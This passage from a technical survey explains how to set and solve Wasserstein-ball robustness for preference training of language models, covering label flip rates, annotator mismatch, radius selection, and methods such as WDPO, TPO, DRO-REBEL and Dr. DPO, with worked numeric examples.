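$$f=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2}.$$

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who judged the same pairs again after three days changed their minds in 32% of cases, which corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. With only 75 comparisons, any flip rate from about 12% to 31% is plausible.

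The formula assumes that each pair has one right answer. If people sincerely split 90 to 10 on every pair and nobody makes a mistake, two different annotators disagree 18% of the time, and the formula gives a flip rate of 10%. Asking the same person twice avoids this problem. But neither method detects an error that annotators make every time, such as always favouring answers with a confident tone.

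Expert relabelling can detect such errors, as long as the experts don't share them. The trainer draws pairs at random and counts how often the experts contradict the recorded label. A sample of suspicious-looking pairs would exaggerate the problem. If the experts contradict a share $c$ of the labels and are wrong at a rate $e$, the flip rate is $f=(c-e)/(1-2e)$. Yeh and colleagues' judges contradicted 25% of the labels they checked. If their majority verdict was wrong in 10% of cases (a guess, since nobody measured it), the flip rate was about 19%. Close pairs usually have more wrong labels than clear ones, so separate estimates for the two groups are useful.

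A trainer who has done this work should usually correct the centre first and use the ball to cover only the remaining uncertainty. In the 74% example, a flip rate known only to lie between 15% and 25% required a radius of 0.08 around the corrected labels. If experts with a negligible error rate contradict 80 of 400 labels, the flip rate is 20%, give or take 4 points, and a radius of 0.06 is enough. With 1,600 relabelled pairs, 0.03 would be enough. More labels from the original annotators would hardly change either figure.

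### Annotators who differ from the users

Suppose two groups prefer opposite answers on 40% of pairs and agree on the rest. Annotators are split 70 to 30 between the groups, while users are split evenly. On the pairs where the groups disagree, the answer favoured by most annotators gets 70% of the annotators' votes but would get 50% of the users'. The label distributions therefore differ by 0.2 on these pairs and by 0 on the rest, which averages to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. As with wrong labels, a larger dataset does not reduce this gap.

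The average of 0.08 can be misleading as a radius. If every pair gets an allowance of 0.08, the ball reaches only a 62/38 split on the divisive pairs, and the model becomes needlessly cautious on pairs everyone agrees about. With a shared budget of 0.08, the ball contains the users' distribution, but the opponent can use the budget on any pairs and will prefer those on which the model is most confident, which are probably the uncontroversial ones. Allowing 0.2 on the divisive pairs and nothing elsewhere is better, because the worst case is then a 50/50 split, the users' actual split. A ball over the shares of the two groups, like the one in *TPO*, achieves something similar without setting an allowance for each pair.

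To measure the mismatch, the trainer needs judgements from some users. Averaging the differences between users' and annotators' vote shares on each pair badly overstates the gap when votes are few. If ten users vote on a pair that divides people evenly, their share differs from 0.5 by an average of 0.12 by chance, which is more than the 0.08 the trainer wants to detect. Pooling the votes avoids this. The trainer can use repeated annotation to find which pairs divide the annotators and who sides with whom. If 400 users then cast one vote each on such pairs, the trainer learns the users' split to within about 5 points, and the average mismatch to within 0.02.

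Such a sample also shows the direction of the mismatch, so the trainer can centre the ball on the users' split and use a small radius for the remaining uncertainty. A large radius makes more sense when no sample is possible, for example because the product has no users yet. The trainer then has to guess how far tastes might differ, and can reasonably base the guess on past differences between groups of annotators.

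When several of these problems occur together, the sum of their radii is always enough, provided the transport cost is a true distance. For example, a flip rate of 0.2 and a mismatch of 0.08 give a radius of 0.28. A ball of that radius around each label would limit the model's confidence to 72%, even on unanimous pairs.

### A shrinking radius or a fixed one?

Much of the theory assumes that the radius shrinks as data accumulate, but wrong labels and unrepresentative annotators call for a fixed radius. Suppose a radius of 0.1 works well in a pilot study with 1,000 pairs, where annotators flip 10% of the labels. Scaling it by $1/\sqrt N$ for the full dataset of 100,000 pairs gives 0.01. The ball then covers a flip rate of only 1%, although the annotators still flip 10% of the labels.

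Keeping the radius fixed can also reduce accuracy. Blanchet and colleagues show that if the radius shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$, the robust model approaches the best one only as fast as the radius shrinks, which is slower than ordinary training. By the same logic, a radius that never shrinks leaves a permanent gap, like the one between 54% and 74% in the earlier example. If the radius shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$, the ball soon has no noticeable effect. At exactly that rate, the robust model is about as accurate as the ordinary one, with a slight preference for models that react less to small changes in the data. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues describes the same behaviour at and above the critical speed for divergence balls. None of these results allows for wrong labels, so they don't justify shrinking a ball that has to cover such labels.

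The conflict also affects computation. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, prove that for smooth losses, a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data can approximately replace the ball. This holds for any radius that tends to zero, whether or not it shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. If the gradient changes at a bounded rate, the approximation error is at most a constant times the square of the radius, while the penalty is proportional to the radius. As a share of the penalty, the error is therefore at most 0.3% times a constant at a radius of 0.003, and 20% times the same constant at a radius of 0.2. The constant depends on the loss and may be large for a neural network.

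A gradient describes small changes, and a flipped label is not a small change. The penalty on the weights of a linear classifier is exact at any radius, and Gao and colleagues extend it to some non-convex losses, but it still treats every label as correct. The formula for a label-only ball, which adds $\rho\max(0,m)$ to the loss, is exact at any radius. A trainer who wants protection against both problems can use it with a fixed radius for the labels, and add a gradient penalty with its own, much smaller radius for the embeddings. (If the ball surrounds a learned reward, the radius may even have to grow during training, as the language model drifts away from the data behind the reward.)

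### Testing several radii on held-out labels

Most practitioners skip these calculations and use cross-validation, training with several radii and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Blanchet and colleagues call this the most popular approach and warn that it can pick the wrong model even with unlimited data. The known guarantee for cross-validation requires almost as many training runs as there are examples, but practitioners typically do five.

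Unreliable labels also make it hard to choose the radius on held-out data, as they did when tuning rDPO, because the held-out labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels. Suppose a model ranks 90% of new pairs correctly, and training with a label-only ball of radius $\rho$ makes it assign probability $1-\rho$ to its preferred response in every pair. If annotators flipped 20% of the held-out labels, the model agrees with only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them. The table shows the model's average logistic loss.

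| Radius | Chance the model gives its favourite | Loss on noisy held-out labels | Loss on clean held-out labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 0.26 | 74% | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.62 | 0.55 |

A trainer who chooses the radius using the noisy labels gets 0.26, which is too large, since the clean labels give 0.1.

Accuracy is a safer measure than loss in this situation, because random flips at a rate below one half bring all accuracies closer together without changing their order. At a flip rate of 20%, models that are truly 90% and 85% accurate score 74% and 71%, so telling them apart takes more held-out labels. However, the radius mostly changes the model's confidence, and accuracy is a poor measure of whether that confidence is right.

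Systematic bias is worse because it can also change how the candidate radii rank. If annotators favour long answers in both the training and the held-out data, the model that has best learned to favour long answers gets the best score, so choosing the radius by held-out score will tend to give a radius at or near zero.

A clean held-out set solves most of the problem of choosing the radius, and it need not be large. With 200 carefully checked pairs, the difference in loss between radii of 0.1 and 0.26 is more than three times its standard error. The trainer should report the final result on different pairs, because the best of several radii tends to look slightly better on the data used to choose it than on new data.

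Clean labels can still be unrepresentative. Experts may label every pair carefully but prefer more technical answers than users do. If the ball is meant to protect against this mismatch, the held-out labels have to come from users. If there are no user labels, the trainer can hold out whole groups of annotators instead of random pairs, and see which radius does best on the omitted group. This at least tests the model on preferences from outside its training data.

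Even with clean and representative labels, validation picks the radius with the best average performance, which may be too small for the ball to contain the test data. In the breast cancer example of Frogner and colleagues, the best radius was far too small for this, and a ball of that size works like any other penalty against overfitting. They also tested the trained classifiers on distributions just outside their ball and found that the protection barely extended past its edge. A trainer who chooses the radius by validation therefore shouldn't claim that the model is robust to a mismatch of 0.08 unless the radius is at least 0.08.

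### Signs of a wrong radius

The easiest check is to train one more model with a radius of zero and compare.

| What to compare | Radius too large | Radius too small |
|---|---|---|
| Margins on the training pairs | Near zero, even where annotators were unanimous | Grow as in ordinary training |
| Predicted preferences | Close to 50% on almost every pair | As confident as in ordinary training, including on wrong labels |
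| Robust loss | Close to 0.69, the loss of a coin toss | Barely above the ordinary loss |
| Accuracy on clean labels | Lower than at radius zero | The same as at radius zero |

A robust loss of 0.69 is a worthless guarantee, because a model that ignores its input would get the same loss. When Frogner and colleagues made the ordinary ball just large enough to contain the test data, the guarantee was no better than random guessing would give on all but one of their datasets, even with 1,000 labelled examples.

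The clearest sign that the ball is too large is a drop in accuracy on clean labels. Small margins alone don't prove it. A label-only radius of 0.4 limits the model to 60% confidence, but the model can still rank every pair correctly, which may be all the trainer needs. Predictions near 50% are also correct if people are divided on most pairs.

Results can match those of ordinary training for reasons other than the radius. If the flip cost is so high that the opponent uses the whole budget to change the embeddings, a larger radius adds no protection against wrong labels. Early stopping or a strong penalty on the weights can also hide the effect of the ball, because either may keep the margins small enough by itself. If the trainer multiplies the radius by ten and the share of flipped labels in the worst case stays at zero, the trainer needs to lower the flip cost before adjusting the radius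 again.

Frogner and colleagues suggest choosing the largest radius at which the model still makes confident predictions. In their experiments, that meant a median confidence of at least 0.7 on unlabelled examples. They propose the rule for their restricted ball, where performance stays level as the radius grows, until confidence collapses. With an ordinary ball, performance peaks at a much smaller radius, so the rule would tend to choose one that is too large. A threshold of 0.7 also makes no sense for pairs on which people split 60 to 40.

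If the radius that covers the likely errors makes the model too cautious, the trainer can instead minimise a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the robust loss. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, prove under mild assumptions that some weight makes the resulting objective an unbiased estimate of the lowest achievable loss. That weight depends on the true distribution, so in practice the trainer must tune it. With a separate label-only ball for each pair, averaging adds nothing new, because giving the robust loss half the weight has exactly the same effect as halving the radius. With a shared budget, the effects differ. At a radius of 0.2 and equal weights, the opponent can shift half the weight of the labels on the most confident fifth of the pairs, whereas a plain ball of radius 0.1 would let the opponent fully reverse the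 labels on the most confident tenth.

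## Solving the training problem

The duality theorem reduces the opponent's problem to a separate search at each example for the replacement with the highest loss after subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost. The trainer has to repeat this search at every model update. If only labels can change, the search takes almost no computation. If the text can change too, an exact search is impractical for a large neural network, and the published methods all replace it with something easier.

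### Why the search is hard

Computers usually maximise a function by gradient ascent, which starts at some point and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of the steepest rise. This reliably finds the highest point if the function is concave, meaning shaped like a single dome, but a model's loss is rarely concave as a function of the data.

Suppose a logistic regression has a single feature $x$ with a weight of 4, so that the margin of a positive example is $4x$. A positive example at $x=0.9$ has a margin of 3.6 and a loss of 0.03. Let the transport cost be half the squared distance, and the penalty coefficient 2. The penalised loss then has two peaks, one at $x=0.83$ with a height of 0.03 and a higher one at $x=-1.07$ with a height of 0.41. Gradient ascent from the recorded example stops at the nearby, lower peak, so the model looks much more robust than it is.

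A neural network can have many such peaks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard for deep networks with ReLU activations, a common activation function with a kink at zero. Any algorithm is therefore very unlikely to find the worst change quickly in every case.

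Text adds another difficulty because there is no small step from one word to another. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each with an integer code. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt has about a million variants that differ by one token and about half a trillion that differ by two. The methods below avoid searching through these variants by changing the embeddings, where small steps are possible.

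### Losses made of concave pieces

Two different concavity conditions make the search manageable. The first applies to the loss alone. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give exact convex reformulations for losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data. The hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-m)$, qualifies for a linear model because both of its pieces are linear in the features and therefore concave.

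The opponent can then maximise each piece separately and pick the best result. Subtracting a convex transport cost leaves each piece concave, however small the penalty is. For the example at $x=0.9$ and a penalty of 2, the constant piece has a maximum of 0, and the piece $1-4x$ has a maximum of 1.4, reached by moving the example to $x=-1.1$. Gradient ascent on the whole hinge loss would not have moved the example, because the loss is flat around 0.9.

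If each piece is also convex in the model's weights, as it is here, the entire training problem becomes one convex programme with no inner search. The logistic loss of a linear model does not qualify because it curves upwards everywhere. The exact programme of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues relies on a different property of the loss, which never rises faster than a large enough penalty when the order is 1. A neural network's DPO loss generally has neither property.

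### A penalty large enough to leave one peak

Sinha and colleagues' condition applies to the sum of the loss and the penalty, so the loss may curve upwards as long as the penalty curves downwards more strongly.

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the data changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then for any two points $z$ and $z'$,

$$\ell(z')\le \ell(z)+\langle\nabla\ell(z),\,z'-z\rangle+\frac{L}{2}\|z'-z\|^2.$$

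Let the transport cost from the recorded example $z_0$ be half the squared distance. The penalty is a quadratic function, so it has an exact expansion of the same form:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|z'-z_0\|^2=\frac{\lambda}{2}\|z-z_0\|^2+\lambda\langle z-z_0,\,z'-z\rangle+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|z'-z\|^2.$$

Write $F(z)=\ell(z)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|z-z_0\|^2$ for the penalised loss. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

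$$F(z')\le F(z)+\langle\nabla F(z),\,z'-z\rangle-\frac{\lambda-L}{2}\|z'-z\|^2.$$

If $\lambda$ exceeds $L$, the penalised loss is therefore strongly concave, meaning that it lies below each of its tangents by an amount that grows with the square of the distance from the point of tangency. It has only one peak, and with a suitable step size each step of gradient ascent reduces the remaining distance to that peak by at least a fixed factor.

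For logistic loss with a single weight $w$, the second derivative with respect to the feature is $w^2\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, where $m$ is the margin. It is largest at $m=0$, where it equals $w^2/4$, so the penalty must exceed $w^2/4$, which is 4 when $w=4$.

The same condition limits how far an example can move. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, so the example moves a distance of $w\,\sigma(-m)/\lambda$, where $m$ is the margin after the move. This is less than $w/\lambda$ because $\sigma(-m)$ is below 1. With $w=4$ and a penalty above 4, no point moves more than 1. For any weight, the condition keeps the distance below $4/w$, so the margin falls by less than 4. At a penalty of 5, the example at 0.9 moves only to 0.877.

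The training procedure has three steps, which the trainer repeats:

1. Draw an example and start the search there.
2. Run gradient ascent on the penalised loss until it is close to the peak.
3. Update the model with the ordinary gradient of the loss, computed at the changed example.

The peak shifts when the model changes, but step 3 doesn't need to account for this, because a small shift in the example near a peak has almost no effect on the penalised loss. For smooth losses, Sinha and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches a stationary point of the penalised objective at the same rate as ordinary training of a non-convex model. Stopping the inner search early adds a fixed error, and their bound on it is proportional to $1/(\lambda-L)$, so a penalty barely above the threshold is a poor choice. With $L=4$, the bound is ten times as large for a penalty of 4.1 as for a penalty of 5.

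### What a fixed penalty gives up

In this procedure the trainer sets a penalty instead of a radius. The radius is the average transport cost of the moves that the search finds, so it is known only afterwards. If every example were at $x=0.9$, a penalty of 5 would correspond to a radius of about 0.0003.

A fixed penalty $\lambda$ still gives an upper bound on the robust loss at any radius $\rho$. The bound is $\lambda\rho$ plus the average penalised loss, and by the duality theorem the robust loss is the minimum of this sum over all penalties. On the training data, the bound is exact at the radius that results from the chosen penalty, but it can be loose at larger radii. At a radius of 0.1, the penalty of 5 gives a bound of 0.53, while the robust loss is 0.25. The minimum is at a penalty of about 2.2, far below the threshold of 4. At that penalty, the opponent leaves most examples nearly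 where they are and moves about one in fifteen to the distant peak.

A large radius corresponds to a small penalty, and when the penalty is too small, gradient ascent is no longer guaranteed to find the worst case. Sinha and colleagues therefore promise only small to moderate levels of robustness. This suits the imperceptible image changes they had in mind much better than it suits a dataset with a few badly wrong examples, because an opponent has to move a few examples a long way to recreate such errors.

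### The threshold for a deep network

A linear model's threshold depends only on its weights. In preference training, the margin is a complicated function of the embeddings, and the curvature of the loss has two parts:

$$\nabla^2\ell=\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^{\top}-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla^2 m.$$

The constant $L$ is therefore at most the largest value of $\tfrac14\|\nabla m\|^2+\|\nabla^2 m\|$ over all inputs. For a linear model, the first term is $w^2/4$ and the second is zero. Nobody knows a useful bound on either term for a language model. The constant also changes during training. If the weight in the small example grew from 4 to 8, the threshold would rise from 4 to 16, and a penalty that was large enough at the start could become too small.

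With ReLU activations there is generally no finite constant, because the slope jumps at each kink. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations instead, and suggest computing the curvature at each training example as an approximate check. This check can miss a problem, because the condition has to hold everywhere the search might go. It also helps to start the search from several points around the same example, since the penalty is too low if the runs end in different places. Agreement between the runs is some evidence that the penalty is high enough, but does not prove it.

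### Labels need no search

None of this matters for binary labels, because each label has only one alternative. As in robust logistic regression, comparing the loss with and without a flip is enough. Both losses come from the same margin, so the model has to process each input-label pair only once. If the pairs share a budget and every flip has the same cost, the only extra work is sorting the pairs by margin.

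If the embeddings can also change, the trainer can run the search once with each label and subtract the flip penalty from the result for the flipped label. The concavity condition must then hold for each label separately. For classification, Sinha and colleagues mostly allow only the features to change, by giving label changes an infinite penalty.

### WDPO's gradient penalty

WDPO, the method in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the inner search. It uses the result of Gao and colleagues that a small ball acts like a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. For an order of 2 and a radius that bounds the root of the transport cost,

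$$\text{robust loss}\;\approx\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|\nabla_z\ell_i\|^2}.$$

The opponent moves each example in the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and moves the most sensitive examples furthest. The approximation that WDPO relies on assumes a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, which suits sampling error but not wrong labels. In its basic form, the algorithm repeats four steps:

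1. Compute the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of pairs.
2. Compute the gradient of each pair's loss with respect to the data.
3. Add the root mean square length of these gradients, times a constant $\rho_0$.
4. Update the model to reduce the sum.

The paper's appendix describes two changes that were necessary in practice. One is to take the gradient at the output of the embedding layer, where tokens have become vectors, because tokens are integers and a gradient with respect to them does not exist. This covers the text that the model reads but not the label, which in DPO data is only which answer is listed as preferred. The implemented method therefore does not model label flips, although the formal definition of the ball includes the label.

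When the model contradicts a pair's label, the gradient penalty can push the model the opposite way from what a trainer with bad labels would want. The gradient's length is $\sigma(-m)$ times the length of $\nabla m$, which measures how sensitive the margin is to the embeddings. The table compares the squared penalty, which the implementation uses, with the penalty from a label-only ball. Both have a coefficient of 0.2, and the margin's sensitivity is 1 throughout.

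| Margin | Gradient penalty | Label-only penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0.107 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.181 | 0 |

The label-only penalty discourages confidence. The gradient penalty is largest on pairs where the model contradicts the label and almost vanishes where the model confidently agrees with it, so training can reduce the penalty by fitting the label, even if the label is wrong. Training can also reduce the penalty by making the margin less sensitive to the embeddings, which may well help against overfitting. Which effect is stronger depends on the network and the data.

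The other change replaces the root mean square with the mean of the squared gradient lengths. When many processors share the training of a large model, each handles only a few pairs at a time, and a root computed from so few is very noisy. The WDPO paper justifies the change with the inequality $\sqrt x\le x$, which holds for $x\ge1$ but reverses between 0 and 1. If every gradient has a length of 0.2, the squared version gives $0.04\rho_0$ and the original gives $0.2\rho_0$, so the squared version is no longer an upper bound on the original.

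The squared version has a better justification as an approximation to the fixed-penalty problem. If the loss were linear around an example with gradient $g$, the opponent's gain would be

$$\max_{\delta}\Big\{\langle g,\delta\rangle-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|^2\Big\}=\frac{\|g\|^2}{2\lambda}.$$

The constant $\rho_0$ therefore plays the role of $1/(2\lambda)$, so a value of 0.01 corresponds to a penalty of 50. This means $\rho_0$ is not a radius and does not measure what share of labels might be wrong. The paper's experiments use values from 0.005 to 100.

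### TPO's three-stage update

*TPO* does search for bad embeddings, but only for the prompt, and it handles label flips with the exact formula for a label-only ball. Each pair belongs to one of several groups, and an update goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch from every group.
2. For each pair, start from the recorded prompt embedding and take $K$ steps of gradient ascent on the label-robust loss minus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|^2$, where $\delta$ is the change to the embedding. After every step, pull $\delta$ back if its squared length exceeds twice the prompt radius.
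3. Average the results within each group, and increase the weights of groups with a high loss. Pull the weights back if they stray further from the training proportions than the group radius allows.
4. Update the model on the weighted loss, with the changed embeddings and group weights held fixed.

Suppose two groups each make up half the data and have losses of 0.4 and 0.6. With a step size of 1, the third stage multiplies their weights by $e^{0.4}$ and $e^{0.6}$, which gives 45% and 55% after rescaling. If the group radius is 0.03, the weights end up at 47% and 53%.

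The penalty $\lambda$ is fixed for each group, because searching for the best value at every update would take too long. The prompt radius then mainly limits how far each prompt can move. This is stricter than a Wasserstein ball, which limits only the average transport cost and so lets the opponent move a few prompts a long way. The limit also removes the guarantee that a fixed penalty would otherwise give. If the same method is applied to the logistic example, with every point at 0.9, a penalty of 2 and a radius of 0.1, no point can move more than 0.45, so none can reach the distant peak. The resulting objective is 0.23, which is below the true robust loss of 0.25 over the ball.

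Each group's loss includes the constant $\lambda\rho$, with that group's own penalty and prompt radius. If these settings differ between groups, the third stage will favour groups with a large constant, even when the search has found nothing harmful in them. The term for label flips, $\rho\max(0,m)$, has a convex kink at a margin of zero, so no finite penalty makes the problem strongly concave where the search can cross that point. Maximising $\ell(m)$ and $\ell(m)+\rho m$ separately and taking the larger value avoids the kink, because both functions are smooth if the network is smooth.

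### The Wasserstein version of DRO-REBEL

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. REBEL, short for "regression to relative reward", lets the language model write new answers during training and has a reward function score them. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, combine it with several kinds of ball and call the family DRO-REBEL. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, the loss is

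$$\ell=\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of the current round and $\eta$ sets the scale. The loss is zero when the change in the model's relative preference for the two answers matches the difference in their scores. In the Wasserstein version, each round has four steps:

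1. Draw a batch of prompts and have the current model write two answers to each.
2. Score the answers with the reward function and keep a copy of the current model as $\pi_t$.
3. Make several updates on this batch. Each one computes the loss above, adds a gradient penalty and takes a step to reduce the sum.
4. Start the next round with the updated model.

The penalty is the one used in WDPO, including the squared lengths and the restriction to the input embeddings. The Wasserstein ball, as formally defined, also allows the score difference to change, but the implementation keeps it fixed.

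Letting the opponent change the scores would achieve little anyway. If it could change only the scores, with a transport cost of half the squared change, the worst case would multiply each pair's squared error by $\lambda/(\lambda-2)$ for any penalty $\lambda$ above 2. A penalty of 4 would double every pair's loss. Because the factor is the same for every pair, the same model would remain best. So this method does not protect against an unreliable reward function, and it does not use preference labels directly. If the reward function learned from wrong labels, their errors reach the language model through the scores.

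### Sinkhorn smoothing

Sinkhorn DRO avoids the search for a single worst replacement. It adds a term to the transport cost that favours plans that spread each example over many destinations. When the cost is half the squared distance, the penalised maximum at an example $z_0$ becomes

$$\lambda\varepsilon\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(z_0,\,\varepsilon I)}\Big[e^{\ell(z)/(\lambda\varepsilon)}\Big].$$

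The trainer draws random points around the example and averages them, giving much more weight to those with a high loss. This needs no concavity and no inner gradient ascent, and a small $\varepsilon$ brings the result close to the original maximum. But a small $\varepsilon$ also keeps the random points close to the example. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the distant peak in the logistic example is more than six standard deviations away, so random draws would almost never reach it. With a larger $\varepsilon$ they would reach it more often, but the result would differ more from that of the original Wasserstein problem.

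### How fast do the estimates improve with more data?

Even a perfect solver only finds the best robust model for the sample at hand. The WDPO paper bounds how far this model is from the one that unlimited data would give. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the robust loss around a sample of $n$ pairs, and $\theta^*$ those that minimise it around the full training distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

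$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{M\sqrt{8\log(2/\delta)}}{\alpha\mu\sqrt n},\qquad M=\log\big(1+e^{4\beta B}\big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta^2e^{4\beta B}}{(1+e^{4\beta B})^2}.$$

The left side is a squared distance, so the distance itself shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. Halving it takes 16 times as much data. For ordinary DPO the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, and four times as much is enough. The bound for WDPO rests on these assumptions:

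- The pairs are independent draws from the training distribution.
- The language model is log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of known features, up to a constant for each prompt. The feature vectors have a length of at most 1.
- The vector of weights has a length of at most $B$.
- For every distribution in the ball, the differences between the two answers' features vary in all directions. The constant $\mu$ is a lower bound on how much they vary in the direction where they vary least.

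The paper states that the analysis extends to smooth neural networks, but even in the simple case the constants are so unfavourable that the bound needs a very large amount of data to be useful. With $\beta=0.1$, $B=1$ and ten features, $\mu$ can be at most 0.4. Both weight vectors have a length of at most 1, so the squared distance between them cannot exceed 4. At 95% confidence, the bound falls below 4 only after about 1.7 million pairs, or almost ten billion with 768 features. The bound also applies only to the distance from the robust optimum for the recorded distribution, which may itself be corrupted.

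Sahu and Wells found a gap in the proof. The proof bounds the sampling error for one fixed model, then applies that bound to a model chosen by training on the same sample. That step needs a bound that holds for all candidate models at once. They supply one for DRO-REBEL, and the squared distance then shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. They also object that the WDPO bound only appears not to depend on $d$, since $\mu$ usually shrinks as features are added, as it does in the calculation above.

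Under further technical conditions, they prove a faster rate of $d/n$ for the squared distance in the Wasserstein version of DRO-REBEL, which matches the rate without a ball. It is less clear whether this rate also holds for WDPO. They present it as a result in their introduction, but in their conclusion they only conjecture it for losses like DPO's. *TPO* proves an $n^{-1/4}$ rate for its fixed-penalty objective, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group. The guarantee for a dataset of 100,000 pairs is therefore based on only 1,000 pairs if that is the size of its smallest group.

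### Computational cost

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they add to an ordinary update, which takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

| Method | What can change | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only ball | Labels | Almost none |
| WDPO | Embeddings | A gradient with respect to the embeddings, and a backward pass through that gradient |
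| TPO | Prompt embeddings, labels, group weights | $K$ further forward and backward passes |
| Wasserstein DRO-REBEL | Embeddings | The same as WDPO, on top of REBEL's new answers and scores in every round |
| Sinkhorn DRO | Anything the trainer can sample | One forward and backward pass for each further random point |

Sinha and colleagues used a procedure that resembles TPO's search, and in their experiments training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. TPO also requires extra computation that the table leaves out. In ordinary DPO, the trainer can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them. TPO's formulas also apply the reference model to the changed prompt, so the trainer has to recompute its probabilities at each step of the search.

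The WDPO paper tests the method on language models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using eight H100 processors. Because of limited computing resources, it reports results for the 8-billion-parameter model only with KLDPO, which uses a KL ball. KLDPO reweights losses that the trainer has already computed, so it needs no second gradient.

To protect against small changes in the embeddings without differentiating through a gradient, a trainer can compute the gradient $g$ once, move the embedding by $g/\lambda$, and train on the changed example as if it were fixed. For large penalties, this closely approximates the squared gradient penalty, and it takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary update. A trainer worried only about labels can skip this step, because the label-only loss needs only the margin that DPO already computes.

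## Down-weighting bad labels, alone or with a Wasserstein ball

A Wasserstein ball that allows label flips still gives full weight to wrong labels already in the data. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO, two variants of DPO, reduce the weight of pairs whose labels conflict with the model's predictions, and unlike rDPO they do not need a flip rate. A few other methods combine robust statistics with a Wasserstein ball to try to handle both bad training data and later distribution shift.

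### Dr. DPO and KLDPO weight pairs in opposite ways

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO". For $N$ pairs with margins $m_i$, its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Dr}}=-\beta'\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-\ell(m_i)/\beta'}\right)=-\beta'\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}\right).$$

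Here $\ell$ is the logistic loss and $\beta'$ is a positive constant, separate from DPO's $\beta$. As $\beta'$ grows, the formula approaches the ordinary average loss. At $\beta'=1$, the default that Wu and colleagues propose, it is the negative logarithm of the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels. Ordinary training averages the negative logarithms instead, so one label with a probability near zero can raise the loss enormously. In Dr. DPO, the same label adds almost nothing to the average probability.

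The gradient of this loss is the ordinary DPO gradient with a weight on each pair:

$$w_i=\frac{\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}}{\frac1N\sum_j\sigma(m_j)^{1/\beta'}}.$$

A pair's weight falls as its loss rises. Wu and colleagues give an example with one correct pair, whose loss is 0.1, and one flipped pair, whose loss is 1. With $\beta'=0.1$, the correct pair gets a weight of about 2 and the flipped pair about 0. With $\beta'=1$, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58 respectively.

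KLDPO, the KL-ball method that accompanies WDPO, does the reverse. The worst distribution in a KL ball gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a positive constant that shrinks as the ball grows. At $\tau=1$, the correct pair gets a weight of 0.58 and the flipped pair 1.42.

Both methods use a KL ball around the observed data, but they differ in sign. Wu and colleagues maximise the log-likelihood over the ball. The log-likelihood is minus the loss, so this picks the distribution on which the model does best. This is the optimistic choice that Blanchet and colleagues suggest for corrupt data, although Wu and colleagues call it a worst case. Dr. DPO therefore lacks the usual guarantee of DRO. In the example with two pairs, its loss at $\beta'=1$ is 0.45, below the average loss of 0.55 on the observed data, which every ball contains.

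To test Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels in Anthropic-HH at random and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 55.2% for DPO. GPT-4 judged its answers better than the dataset's preferred ones in 61.7% of cases, compared with 49.0% for DPO. Dr. DPO also ranked more pairs correctly with no labels flipped (66.2% against 63.6%), which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors in the original labels.

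Down-weighting reduces a wrong label's weight only once the model has learned from other pairs to contradict it. DPO usually starts from the reference model, where every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight, so Dr. DPO starts out as ordinary DPO. If the model memorises the wrong label first, the label's weight goes up instead. If the trainer computes the average over a small batch, each pair's weight is relative only to the other pairs in that batch, and a batch of one pair gives ordinary DPO.

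### Hölder-DPO and the redescending property

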